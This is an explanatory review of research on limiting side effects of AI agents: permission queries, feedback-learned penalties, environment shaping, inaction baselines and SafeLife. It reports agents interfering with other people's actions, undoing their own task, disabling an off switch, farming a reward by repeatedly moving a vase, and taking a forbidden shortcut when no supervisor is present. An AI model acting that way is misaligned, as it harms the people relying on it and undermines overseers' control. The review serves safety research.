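Suppose two routes both change feature A, and one also changes B while the other also changes C. The owner would allow changes to A with probability 0.5, and to B and C with probability 0.6 each. A robot might pick the route most likely to be allowed and ask first about the feature on it that the owner is most likely to allow, which is B or C. It then needs 2.24 questions on average to find an allowed route or learn that there is none. Starting with A takes 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes at once. But if A has a probability of 0.9, and B and C only 0.1 each, starting with B takes 2.09 questions on average and starting with A takes 2.71. This is because the owner will probably refuse both B and C, and those two refusals rule out both routes.

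Computing the best sequence exactly is slow, taking about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets on a six-by-six grid. Zhang and colleagues therefore use two rules of thumb. The simpler one asks about the feature whose answer should bring the robot closest to either outcome, and the other also estimates how likely it is that a permitted route exists. In tests with 10 to 14 carpets and 200 trials per setting, both needed nearly as few questions as the exact method. The second was slightly better but took slightly longer.

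In the crossing example, this criterion also favours asking about the top first, which takes 1.4 questions on average, compared with 1.9 for asking about the middle first. However, it does not account for the value of the routes. If the middle had a 0.3 probability of being permitted, the agent would still ask about the top first, although asking about the middle first would be worth slightly more (8.98 instead of 8.92). Zhang and colleagues leave the value of routes to future work.

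Both papers assume that the answers are independent of one another. This is hard to believe for the vases, since an owner who would accept three broken vases would usually accept one. Suppose that every owner who permits the middle also permits the top, with the same overall probabilities as before. A refusal for the top then implies a refusal for the middle, so an agent that ignored the connection would waste a question by asking about the middle after a refusal for the top. Asking about the top first is worth 7.4, and asking about the middle first is worth 6.7.

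### What a yes leaves out

An agent that learns a change is permitted does not learn how much the owner minds it. If the owner permits both crossings, the agent takes the middle and breaks three vases to save two steps, because permitted changes carry no penalty. The owner may have meant only that either loss would be bearable. To choose the top, the agent would have to ask which crossing the owner prefers.

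People also give permission without foreseeing the consequences. Zhang and colleagues mention a robot that leaves doors open and lets the cat escape. An owner who is asked whether the robot may open a door might well say yes without thinking of the cat. In the crossing example, suppose that one in ten permissions for the top crossing is a mistake that loses the owner 100 points. The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.1 × 100 = 6, which reduces the value of asking from 7.64 to 1.64. More questions about the same vase won't help if the owner has forgotten that it belongs to a neighbour.

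If the owner refuses everything, the robot stops and reports that it can't reach the goal safely. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that stopping is no use when the agent is supposed to finish its task and keep unavoidable harm as low as it can. Such an agent has to learn how bad each harm is.

### Learning penalties from feedback

Saisubramanian and colleagues let a deployed agent learn penalties for side effects that its designers left out. The agent collects examples of states and actions labelled with penalties, then fits a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the penalties for other states and actions. It then plans again to minimise the predicted penalty within the slack. The examples can come from several sources, each of which distorts what the agent learns.

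| Source | How the agent gets its examples | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | A person scores randomly chosen actions | Few people can give accurate numbers |
| Strict approval | A person rejects every harmful action | Mild and severe harms get the same penalty |
| Lenient approval | A person rejects only severe harms | Mild harms look harmless |
| Corrections | A person watches a run, stops bad actions and names better ones | Every action except the named one counts as harmful there |
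| Demonstrations | A person performs the task | Any step the agent would have taken differently counts as harmful, and unvisited states are missing |
| Exploration | The agent tries actions and receives penalties | Most examples come from near its usual route |

On the walled grid, a strict reviewer rejects both crossings, so both get the same penalty and the agent takes the middle one because it is shorter. If the slack is at least 2, the agent breaks fewer vases with a lenient reviewer, who objects to three broken vases but not to one and so teaches it to take the top crossing.

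Demonstrations can mislead the agent in another way. Suppose the owner demonstrates the top crossing and begins by stepping up. The agent would have stepped right, so it records the step to the right as harmful, though that step breaks nothing. The agent gets no example of the step that breaks three vases, because the owner never went near it.

The researchers compared these sources on 15-by-15 grids. In one task, the robot pushed a box over surfaces it could damage, with penalties of 5 for mild harm and 10 for severe harm. In the other, a car could splash pedestrians. When harm was avoidable, 500 examples of exact penalties or strict approval reduced it substantially, and corrections also worked with few examples. Demonstrations did not always minimize harm, even with many more examples. When every route for the box did some harm, strict approval performed worse than before, for the same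 reason as on the walled grid.

All the human sources fail if the agent's state leaves out information that determines whether an action is harmful. When the researchers removed the surface type from the box-pushing state, the same action in the same state was sometimes harmful and sometimes harmless, so the agent couldn't learn the difference. A designer could easily make this omission by including only what the task needs.

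Exploration saves the person time, but the agent causes damage while it learns. An agent that follows its usual route but takes a random action one step in ten would walk into the three vases in at least 81% of its runs. Saisubramanian and colleagues had their agents explore in a simulator, where no real harm occurs. But whoever puts the penalties into the simulator must already know about the harms.

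### Changing the room

Environment shaping requires no learning from the agent. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, the agent plans its task without regard to side effects and shows a person some sample runs. If these do too much harm, the person considers a list of possible changes to the surroundings and picks the one with the highest utility:

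utility = penalty before − penalty after − cost of the change

The agent then plans again in the changed environment. If it can no longer do its task well enough, the person undoes the change and tries another. The process ends when the harm is tolerable, no change is worth making, or no changes are left on the list.

In the crossing example, suppose the penalty is 5 points for each broken vase and 1 point for each vase moved. An agent that ignores the vases goes through the middle, so moving the three vases there loses 3 points but avoids losing 15. Moving the top vase saves nothing, because the agent doesn't go that way. The person therefore clears the middle cell, and the agent reaches the goal in four steps without breaking anything.

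Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested the method on a robot that could dirty a rug or knock over a vase. The person could choose among 24 changes, including moving the vase, taking up the rug and covering it with a protective sheet. After at most five sample runs, the person could select a change that prevented the harm without altering the robot's route, even when harm was unavoidable in the original room. Feedback on single actions reduced harm only when the agent generalised from it, because the agent could otherwise respond to a rejection by switching to another action that was just as bad.

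In a second simulation, cars drove fast over potholes. The road authority could lower the speed limit at a cost of 0.5 per pothole or fill potholes at a cost of 2 each. Shaping reduced more harm as the number of cars grew from 10 to 300, because one repair helps everyone who uses the road, whereas feedback requires someone to supervise each car.

The researchers also surveyed people recruited online and analysed 180 valid responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car.

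| Response | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.66% (water sprayed on a wall) | 87.77% (bumps at potholes), 57.22% (hard braking) |
| Average tolerance, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| Trust unaffected | 52.22% | 50.55% |
| Trust may suffer if the effects continue | 34.44% | 42.78% |
| Would help to prevent it | 74.45% (protective sheet) | 92.5% (pothole sensor) |

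Of those willing to use the protective sheet, 64.39% said they would pay $10 for it, or about 48% of everyone asked about the robot. The products were hypothetical, so actual purchases could be lower. The pothole sensor also limits the car's speed, which makes it a change to the car more than to the road, so the 92.5% figure is weak evidence that people would alter their surroundings. The answers about the sheet are more relevant and suggest that many people would make a cheap, simple change.

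Larger changes are harder to justify. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that a permanent change can interfere with later tasks or with other agents, and that some changes require skills the user doesn't have. As with every method that relies on feedback, someone must also notice the harm first.

### Harm that depends on the whole run

Some harms build up over several steps, and no single step causes them. A muddy robot might cross a floor once without leaving a mark but ruin it by going back and forth. The designer could add a counter to the state, just as the crossing example records which vases are whole, but would first have to work out what to count.

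Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, learn patterns of undesirable behaviour from complete runs. Each run has a label such as "no side effect", "mild" or "severe", so nobody has to assign it a number. A recurrent neural network, which processes a run step by step and keeps a summary of the earlier steps, learns to predict the label. The agent then maximises its reward subject to a limit on the predicted proportion of harmful runs, with a Lagrange multiplier setting the penalty for exceeding that limit.

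In one test, an agent had to cross a plane with a dirty zone between it and the goal. One time step in the zone counted as no harm, two or three as mild harm, and four or more as severe harm. In another test, a heating system had to keep a server room from staying above 21°C for more than one step in a row. The researchers required 95% of runs to be free of side effects. In the first test, an agent that ignored side effects caused harm in almost every run, while the new method nearly always met the requirement. The new method also met it in most training runs of the heating test.

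A simpler version of the agent used the label to make every action in a harmful run less likely, including the harmless ones, and it never met the limit in the first test. The successful version uses a model of the environment to calculate how each action affected the predicted label, so it can change the few actions that caused the harm.

Low and colleagues also compared their method with that of Saisubramanian and colleagues on grids where harm can be attributed to single steps. Their method's average penalty was 0.30, against 0.76 for the other method, when pushing boxes, and 2.97 against 8.24 when driving. All four standard deviations were larger than the averages, so these differences are less impressive than they look.

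The method needs a lot of labelling. The network learned from nearly 200,000 labelled runs for each of the two tests in which harm was spread over a run. Labelling that many would take a person about 550 hours at one every ten seconds. The runs also came from an agent that had not yet learned to avoid side effects, so outside a simulator much of the harm would already have happened.

### Rules inferred from danger signals

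Language models may need far fewer examples, because they can form a hypothesis from a handful of runs. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested this on five of the grids from Leike and colleagues. A language model writes a complete plan, and after the run it is told its reward and which steps were dangerous, but not why or to what degree. It then writes itself rules in plain English and carries only those rules into the next round. Each trial had three rounds of three runs.

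In the grid where a box blocks the way, pushing the box into a corner gives a reward of 45 but a hidden performance score of 35, while the reversible route gives 43 on both. Gallego ran three trials each with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both models had a median hidden score of 43, though at least one Claude trial ended at 35. One rule that emerged was that the box's cell is dangerous to enter from the north, which is correct and easy for a person to check. When the models reflected on reward alone, both had a median hidden score of 35. In a boat-racing grid, reflecting on reward alone lowered Claude's median hidden score from 20 to −10.

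The results were less consistent in a grid where taking a forbidden shortcut is punished only when a supervisor is present. Gemini matched the careful route's score of 41 in every trial, but Claude's median was 25.

False alarms can remove the benefit of the warnings altogether. When one in ten harmless steps also triggered a warning, Claude's hidden score on the box grid fell from 43 to 35. That is the score for pushing the box into the corner, though Gallego reports it as 81% of the original score and calls the policy partially safe. With false alarms on one step in five, the score on the supervisor grid fell to 17, the score for taking the shortcut. The warnings therefore no longer made the agent any safer on these two grids, although the reported average loss across all five was 15%, even with false alarms on half of all harmless steps.

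The signal also depends on a person or monitor recognising danger. Gallego argues that this is easier than writing rules, since a reviewer can flag a bad push without being able to explain when pushes are bad. That seems right for a box stuck in a corner, but it doesn't help with harm that nobody notices until later.

Every route to the goal in the walled grid triggers a warning, whereas the box grid has a route that triggers none. Breaking three vases would produce a single warning, just as breaking one would, so the agent could not learn from the warnings that the top crossing is better. Gallego's formal objective requires the expected number of warnings to be zero, which amounts to the strict rule, so the agent stays at the start.

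## What the harm is measured against

The starting state is an adequate baseline for the crossing example, where nothing changes unless the agent acts. In an occupied house, people, pets and the weather also change things, so the room at the start may differ from the room as it would be if the agent had stayed put. A designer who wants to penalize the agent's effects then has to choose a baseline, and there are four main candidates:

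- the starting state: the room as it was when the agent began;
- inaction since the start: the room as it would be now if the agent had done nothing at all;
- stepwise inaction: the room as it would be now if the agent had done nothing for its last step only;
- a default policy run from the start: the room as it would be now if the agent had followed some chosen course, such as keeping a car on the road, from the beginning.

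Doing nothing is the simplest default policy, so inaction since the start is a special case of a default policy run from the start.

### Stopping what others do

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. Suppose the owner is giving away the top vase and will collect it just after the agent's second step. The agent can use one step to lock the owner out. It loses w points for each vase that is broken or gone at the end. If the door is unlocked, the top vase is gone whether the agent takes the top crossing, which scores 14 − w, or stays put, which scores −w. If the agent locks the door and stays put, it loses only 1 point. So when w is above 15, the agent locks the owner out and never delivers the parcel.

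If harm is measured against what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, the vase is missing from the baseline too, and there is nothing to gain by locking the door. Crossing at the top earns the full 14 points whatever weight the harm is given, because the top cell is empty when the agent gets there.

Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference and tested for it in 2018 with a grid called Sushi. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent has an unrelated task that takes the same number of steps whether or not the agent knocks the dish off the belt. On a scale from 0 (knocking the dish off) to 1 (leaving it alone), an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with either inaction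 baseline.

The unreachability penalty didn't cause interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent can't restore the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, Krakovna called this an artefact of the grid.

Rewarding the agent for preserving future tasks also encourages it to interfere, for example by stopping someone from eating sushi, because eaten sushi can't be used in later tasks. Krakovna and colleagues formally defined this incentive in 2020. An agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy earns more than the default policy when the task reward is removed and only the extra reward for future tasks remains. Their smallest example has two states. By default the world moves from the first to the second and can't return, but the agent can hold it in the first,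 from which both are reachable. The agent gets more reward by holding it there unless future tasks are at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely to need the second state as the first, which is a hundred times as likely at γ = 0.99.

Their remedy is an imaginary reference agent that has followed the default policy from the start. Both agents attempt the future task, and the real agent gets its reward only when both have reached the goal. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent n′, the future task is worth

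γ^max(n, n′)

so the real agent gains nothing by doing better than the reference agent. If the reference agent can't complete the task at all, because the customer has eaten the sushi, the task is worth 0 to the real agent too. On a version of Sushi where interfering takes longer, agents without this comparison interfered once per episode when the program calculated the reward exactly, and 0.64 times when it used a neural network. With the comparison, the figures were 0 and 0.05. Side effects on the other grids were the same with and without it.

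Krakovna and colleagues prove that the comparison removes the incentive to interfere when the result of every action is certain. Chance makes the problem harder. Suppose there is a 10% probability that someone will walk in and knock over a vase. The agent should leave that person alone if they come, and should not break the vase if they don't. Comparing the outcome with an average of the two cases doesn't achieve this, because the agent would have to know what would have happened on this particular occasion. A simulator can work that out by replaying the same random numbers, but it is unclear how anyone could do so for a real room.

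### Undoing the task

Using inaction since the start as the baseline causes problems when the task is to prevent what would happen by default. In another of the 2018 grids, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase differs from the baseline, and the agent may lose points for it at every step. After earning the 50 points, the agent can stop these losses by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

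Even a tiny penalty is enough to make the agent put the vase back. With a discount factor of 0.99, if the agent would need five steps to get from the state with the rescued vase to the baseline state with the broken one, the unreachability is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05. The agent has already collected the reward, so it loses nothing by putting the vase back. In the experiments, agents with discounted unreachability or relative reachability penalties scored 0 with this baseline because the penalty led them to cause the harm the task was meant to prevent, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

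The result also depends on the deviation measure. Without discounting, penalizing only lost options did not lead to offsetting. An agent that has rescued the vase can still break it, so the agent has lost no options and has no penalty to escape. Penalizing any change in the agent's options led to offsetting with or without discounting.

### The open door

With stepwise inaction, the agent has no reason to put the vase back on the belt. Once the vase is off, it would stay off if the agent did nothing, so the new baseline contains an unbroken vase. All the stepwise penalties did well on this test.

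A simple stepwise comparison misses delayed harm. When an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing for the last step would not have saved it. Inaction rollouts are meant to catch such cases. After each action, a model simulates doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state, and the penalty depends on how the two futures differ. The dropped vase breaks in only one of them, so the agent is penalized when it lets go.

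Comparing the futures at a single moment would miss anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore combine all later moments into a rollout value:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) [ V(s) + γ V(I(s)) + γ² V(I(I(s))) + … ]

Here I(s) is the state that follows s if the agent does nothing, and V is whatever the deviation measure compares, such as the reachability of a particular state.

Rollouts still don't lead the agent to clean up after an action the task requires. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent at home has to go to a shop. It must open the door to leave, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it.

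Suppose the trip is worth 17 points if the agent leaves the door open and 16 if it uses a step to close it, and a broken vase subtracts 5 points. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The agent opens the door. If it did nothing from now on, the vase would break. If it had done nothing for this step, the door would be shut and the vase would survive. The agent loses 5 points.
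2. The agent walks away or closes the door. The baseline is now an agent standing idle outside an open door, and in that future the vase breaks. Walking away is no worse than this, so the agent loses nothing more. Closing the door is better, but the agent gets no credit for it.

The agent loses 5 points whether it closes the door or walks away, and walking away saves a step. If the penalty applies to any change, not only losses, the agent loses another 5 points for closing the door, because doing so alters what would have happened.

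If harm is measured against what would have happened had the agent done nothing since the start, the baseline is the agent still at home with the door shut. The agent then loses 5 points if the vase breaks and none if it closes the door in time.

| Baseline and measure | Leave the door open | Close the door | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, losses only | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Stepwise, any change | 12 | 6 | 0 |
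| Inaction since the start | 12 | 16 | 0 |

The stepwise penalty can also prevent a harmless errand. If the penalty for a broken vase is more than 17 points, the stepwise agent stays at home, because it receives the full penalty for opening the door even if the vase never breaks. When harm is measured against inaction since the start, the agent goes out and closes the door at any penalty above 1 point.

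The next table compares three baselines under a discounted relative reachability penalty. The first two behaviour columns come from the 2018 experiments, and the last follows from the reasoning above.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi | Keeps the vase safe | Closes the door |
| Inaction since the start | Leaves the sushi | Puts the vase back | Closes the door |
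| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi | Keeps the vase safe | Leaves the door open |

### Repair and undoing

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting. In each case the agent cancels the effects of its own earlier action and brings the world closer to what would have happened by default. We want the agent to close the door but not to put the vase back.

This matters when harm is unavoidable, because repair may be the best thing the agent can do afterwards. Suppose the agent in the crossing example could mend a vase in three steps, and the penalty applies to the room as the agent leaves it. With inaction since the start as the baseline, taking the top crossing and then mending the vase is worth 14 − 3 = 11, however high the penalty weight w. A stepwise agent loses w points when the vase breaks and gets nothing back for mending it. At w = 20 it stays at home,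 although it could have delivered the parcel and left all four vases whole.

The door example changed Krakovna's mind. She and her colleagues favoured the stepwise inaction baseline in their 2018 paper, but in 2020 they recommended running the default policy from the start, and she told AXRP that she no longer considers the stepwise baseline a good idea. The change brings back the incentive to undo the task. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the agent should undo an effect only if it is not part of the task's objective. By that rule, the agent should close the door, which it opened only to get to the shop, but leave the vase off the belt, because saving the vase was the objective.

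They suggest leaving this distinction to the task reward. The designer could give 1 point for every step in which the vase is whole, instead of 50 points once, so that the agent would lose points by letting it break. The original reward was a poor one. Krakovna recalled that in the first version of the grid, the agent repeatedly moved the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward each time.

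This works on the belt if the reward is large enough. The penalty at each step is about 0.05 times the weight, so a reward of 1 point per step is enough for weights up to about 20. Above that, the agent again does better if the vase breaks.

Such a reward is harder to write for a task whose benefits come later. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, gave the example of a cure for cancer. The cure is valuable because of what people do with the extra years, and no reward function could list all of that. If the baseline is a world without the cure, everything the patients go on to do departs from it. But the designer can't exempt everything that follows from the task. A nuclear power plant produces electricity and pollution, and the agent that builds it should clean up the pollution. Krakovna agreed that the two kinds of effect are hard to separate and had no firm answer.

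She mentioned the option of resetting the baseline whenever the agent completes a task or part of one, though she called this ad hoc. In the belt example, a reset just after the agent rescues the vase would remove its reason to put the vase back. In the door example, however, "leave the house" could count as part of the task. The reset would then happen while the door was open, and the agent would again have no reason to close it. To time the reset correctly, the designer must know which effects still need cleaning up.

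One of the 2018 penalties, undiscounted relative reachability counting only losses and measured against inaction since the start, seems to handle both cases. It passed the belt test, and it should also make the agent close the door, since a broken vase is a permanent loss. It succeeds because it doesn't penalize anything reversible, so the agent never gains by reversing the result of its task. For the same reason, though, an agent could leave every cupboard open. It was also one of the penalties that led agents to disable the off switch. And it gives the wrong incentive again if a good result has permanent consequences. For example, if a patient whom the agent has cured decides to cut down an old tree, the agent has a reason to stop the patient, because the tree would have survived if the agent had done nothing.

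### When doing nothing is harmful

Krakovna and colleagues say that a default policy represents what would happen anyway and need not be safe. If the default turns out badly, they don't count the result as the agent's side effect. This is sensible when a customer is about to eat some sushi, but less so when other people depend on the agent to act.

The 2018 paper gives the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent stopped acting at any moment, the car would crash. With stepwise inaction as the baseline, the agent loses no points for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but a designer would have to specify a separate default for each task.

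Running the default from the start has a different weakness when an agent operates for a long time. After a year of housework, a robot's effects would be measured against a year in which it did nothing. Krakovna pointed out that this imagined world becomes less relevant as it drifts further from the real one.

A disastrous enough default can remove the penalty altogether. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, imagine an AI system that prevents a second one from destroying most of the world. The reference agent, which did nothing, is left in the ruined world and can't complete any future task. The reward for preserving future tasks is then 0 whatever the real agent does, so only the task reward affects its behaviour. They have not tested this argument in experiments.

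A smaller disaster has the same effect in the crossing example. Suppose a shelf will fall and break all four vases after the second step unless the agent spends its first step propping it up. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the vases all break in the baseline too, so the agent incurs no penalty for breaking them. It ignores the shelf and takes the middle crossing at every penalty weight. If the baseline is the starting state and w is between 1 and 14, the agent props up the shelf and takes the top crossing. The starting-state baseline also led to interference in Sushi, but here the owner would want the agent to interfere.

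### The stolen insulin

Inaction can also be a choice that needs defending. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) models an old dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to take it. His next delivery is two hours away. Each hour he waits, he dies with probability 0.6, so he survives until the delivery with probability 0.4² = 0.16. If he steals the insulin, the probability is 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die.

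| | Hal waits | Hal steals |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that Hal dies | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Probability that Carla dies | 0 | 0.25 |
| Expected deaths | 0.84 | 0.50 |

A penalty that counts only losses relative to an inaction baseline favours waiting. The baseline already includes Hal's probable death, so stealing is penalised for adding a 0.25 risk to Carla but gets no credit for lowering the risk to Hal. A designer could add Hal's survival to the task reward, but would have to know in advance that waiting was dangerous.

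Kolker and colleagues judge waiting and stealing by the same standards. Their planner accepts several moral theories at once, each with a rank. Under a utilitarian theory that assigns −10 to each death, stealing has an expected value of −5 and waiting has −8.4, so the theory recommends stealing. A theory that forbids any chance of breaking the law recommends waiting. If one theory ranks above the other, the planner follows the higher-ranked one.

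If theories have equal rank, the planner evaluates each possible outcome of each policy in hindsight. An outcome counts against a policy if it violates a theory, another policy could have avoided the violation, and that other policy had better prospects beforehand under the same theory. Kolker and colleagues add up the probabilities of such outcomes to get the policy's non-acceptability, and the planner picks a policy with the lowest total. They tested this on a longer version of the Hal and Carla example, in which Hal may be caught on the way and can leave money for Carla.

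| Theories and ranks | Choice | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's life and Carla's life, equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's life first, Carla's second | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's life first, Hal's second | Wait | 0 |
| Both lives and a ban on stealing, all equal | Steal | 0.237 |

When the ban allowed stealing with compensation, Hal left the larger sum and the non-acceptability was 0.147. But that test also ranked Carla's life below Hal's, so the money may not explain the lower figure.

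The zeros come from strict rankings, which remove the dilemma by letting the smallest benefit to one person outweigh any risk to the other. Equal rankings are more informative because a positive total indicates that even the best policy is open to a serious objection.

Inaction can also serve as a standard of value. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines baseline value as the expected reward, by the designer's true preferences, if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that achieves less than this does harm on balance. Under this standard, the agent has no reason to keep the world close to how it would be without the agent, so it gets credit for changes that people want. However, someone has to know the designer's preferences, and penalties for side effects are meant for cases where nobody can write them down. The standard is also too lenient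 to distinguish between the crossings, since both are better than having no agent if each vase is worth 5 points to the owner.

### The five answers when no policy is harmless

To compare the five answers in such a case, suppose two more vases stand on a shelf near the start, under a leaking pipe. They will break after ten steps unless the agent has reached the goal, where it turns off the water. With these vases added, staying put breaks two vases, taking the top crossing breaks one, and taking the middle crossing breaks three. If every state with a broken vase is forbidden, every policy eventually enters a forbidden state.

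No policy satisfies a strict prohibition, so the agent has no policy to follow. The planner can report this, but two vases break if the agent stands still while the designer reconsiders. If the designer has forbidden only the two vase cells in column 3, standing still satisfies the rule, so the planner reports no conflict even though the same two vases break.

With a price per vase, the agent's choice depends on the baseline:

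| Baseline | Top crossing | Middle crossing | Staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 14 − w | 16 − 3w | −2w |
| Inaction since the start, losses only | 14 − w | 16 − 3w | 0 |

If harm is measured against the starting state, the top crossing is best at every weight above 1, and raising the weight no longer keeps the agent at home. If harm is measured against what would have happened had the agent done nothing since the start, the agent gets no credit for the two vases it would save, so above w = 14 it stays home and they break. A limit on the total number of broken vases shows more clearly that some breakage is unavoidable, since no policy can meet a limit below one.

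Ranking the objectives works better here than in the original example. Putting the vases first used to keep the agent at home, but now leads it to take the top crossing. Three of the six possible rankings of goal, vases and steps now have this result, up from one. The other three rank steps above vases, and the agent either takes the middle crossing or doesn't move.

The baseline matters for an agent that preserves options, much as it does for one penalized for each broken vase. The six vases now have 64 possible arrangements. Compared with the starting state, the top crossing makes half of them unreachable and staying put makes three quarters unreachable, so the agent has good reason to cross. Compared with inaction since the start, staying put loses nothing, while the top crossing loses the 8 arrangements in which the top vase is whole and the two on the shelf are broken, so the agent stays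 put if the weight is above 112.

Asking is still worthwhile, but waiting for an answer is no longer safe. The top crossing takes six steps, so the agent must set out within four steps. An agent that treats everything as forbidden until the owner permits it has no acceptable plan if the owner is out. If the owner is in, the agent should say what will break in each case and ask which loss the owner prefers. It shouldn't ask "May I break this vase?", because refusing permission for every route won't save all the vases.

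### Intended and incidental effects

The dispute over baselines would be much easier to settle if an agent could distinguish the intended effects of its task from the incidental ones. It could then keep the intended effects and judge the rest against what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start. It would close the door, leave the rescued vase off the belt and clean up the power plant's pollution.

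The deletion test of Lindner and colleagues, which checks whether the goal still holds without a given effect, is a possible starting point. If the wind didn't break the vase in the door example, the agent would still reach the shop, so the breakage is incidental. If the vase on the belt didn't come off, it would break and the task would fail, so its removal is intended. Both answers are right, but the second requires the goal to be an unbroken vase. Under the original goal of taking the vase off once, the agent succeeds even if the vase breaks later, so the test would not protect the vase.

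The cure for cancer is a harder case for this test. If the agent's stated goal is to produce an effective drug, the plan still meets that goal with the patients' later lives deleted from it. The benefits therefore count as incidental, and the agent has a reason to cancel them. If the goal is for people to live longer and do as they choose, the test protects those benefits, but the designer has then already specified which consequences matter. Krakovna expects agents to need some information about human preferences here, and she allows that there may be no elegant choice of baseline.

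## Whether the methods work beyond small grids

The calculations for the crossing example all rely on a complete list of its 52 states. A house has too many states to list. Thirty objects that can each be whole or broken have 2³⁰ possible combinations, or about a billion, even ignoring their positions. In such a setting, an agent has to estimate values from experience, and nobody can check its estimates against the exact values.

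### What becomes harder

Relative reachability suffers most, because it requires the reachability of every state from every other. That takes 52² = 2,704 numbers for the crossing example and about 10¹⁸ for a billion states. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give this quadratic growth as a reason to use attainable utility instead, which needs only one value function for each auxiliary reward. (The exact future-task method had already run out of memory on the larger Soko-coin grid.)

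The effects of inaction are also harder to compute, because the rollouts used to detect delayed harm need a simulator. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans add that these rollouts give the wrong penalty for any action that needs a follow-up. If the agent jumps, the simulated agent does nothing afterwards to prepare for landing, so the real agent is penalized for a fall it would have avoided. They suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead of inaction.

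A more accurate simulator can make matters worse. In a chaotic environment, even walking across a room eventually alters the weather, so an agent that predicts consequences better finds more impact in every action and has more reason to do nothing. The review proposes comparing probabilities instead of single courses of events. A robot's walk changes which days will be rainy but hardly changes the probability of rain, so the walk would incur almost no penalty. In 2021 the three researchers knew of no method that did this.

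### Tuning the weight blind

Designers often start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the agent does its task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans warn that this can take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. In the crossing example with a reward of 7.5 for arriving, the top crossing is best only when the penalty per vase is between 1 and 1.5. A designer who starts at 14 and keeps halving the penalty goes from 1.75, where the agent stays at home, to 0.875, where it breaks three vases.

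The designer may not notice the mistake, because the agent has finally delivered the parcel and there may be no measure of harm to check. Outside a simulator, testing any weight that is too low also causes real damage.

When an agent learns by trial and error, a higher penalty may not have the effect that the exact values predict. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a simulated agent that has to reach a goal without hitting pillars, and compares a larger collision penalty with an extra reward term that steers the agent away from the pillars. Raising the penalty from 0.2 to 5 or 10, with ten training runs for each, did not reproduce the effect of the extra term. An even larger penalty might have worked, or it might have overwhelmed the reward for reaching the goal.

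### Attainable utility in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the best-known test of side effects on larger grids. The test is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell is alive or dead and the number of live neighbours determines what happens to it next. SafeLife adds an agent that can move, create or destroy a neighbouring cell, or do nothing. The eight cells around the agent don't come to life or die on their own, so the agent can disrupt a changing pattern just by walking past. The levels are randomly generated and have billions of possible states.

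Turner and colleagues rewarded agents for building grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. Green cells did not affect the reward, but each green pattern the agent disturbed typically added about 4 to SafeLife's hidden side-effect score.

Their attainable utility agent trained in three stages:

1. It moved at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learned to reduce each observation to a single number. This number became the only auxiliary reward, and nobody chose what it should represent.
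2. For a million steps, a second network learned Q(s, a), the total auxiliary reward the agent could collect after taking action a in state s.
3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent learned its task using the reward

R(s, a) − λ | Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅) |

where R is the task reward, ∅ is doing nothing for one step, and λ is the penalty weight, which rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

This design avoids two of the obstacles. It uses one learned function in place of the reachability of every pair of states, and that function's estimate for ∅ in place of a simulation of inaction. The researchers tuned the settings on one task and used the same settings on the other three.

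Four other agents served as baselines for the main agent. Two had no penalty and were trained with the standard algorithms PPO and DQN. A third, "naive" agent lost points for every cell that differed from the starting state. The fourth used attainable utility with a random function of the observation in place of the autoencoder. The table compares the main agent with PPO and describes the naive agent.

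| Task | Attainable utility: task reward | Attainable utility: side effects | Naive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, easy levels | Slightly above PPO | 27.8% of PPO's | Few side effects, less reward |
| Remove, easy levels | About equal to PPO | About 75% of PPO's | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build, more green cells | Below PPO | 63% of PPO's | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build, with new cells appearing at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% of PPO's | Usually no reward at all |

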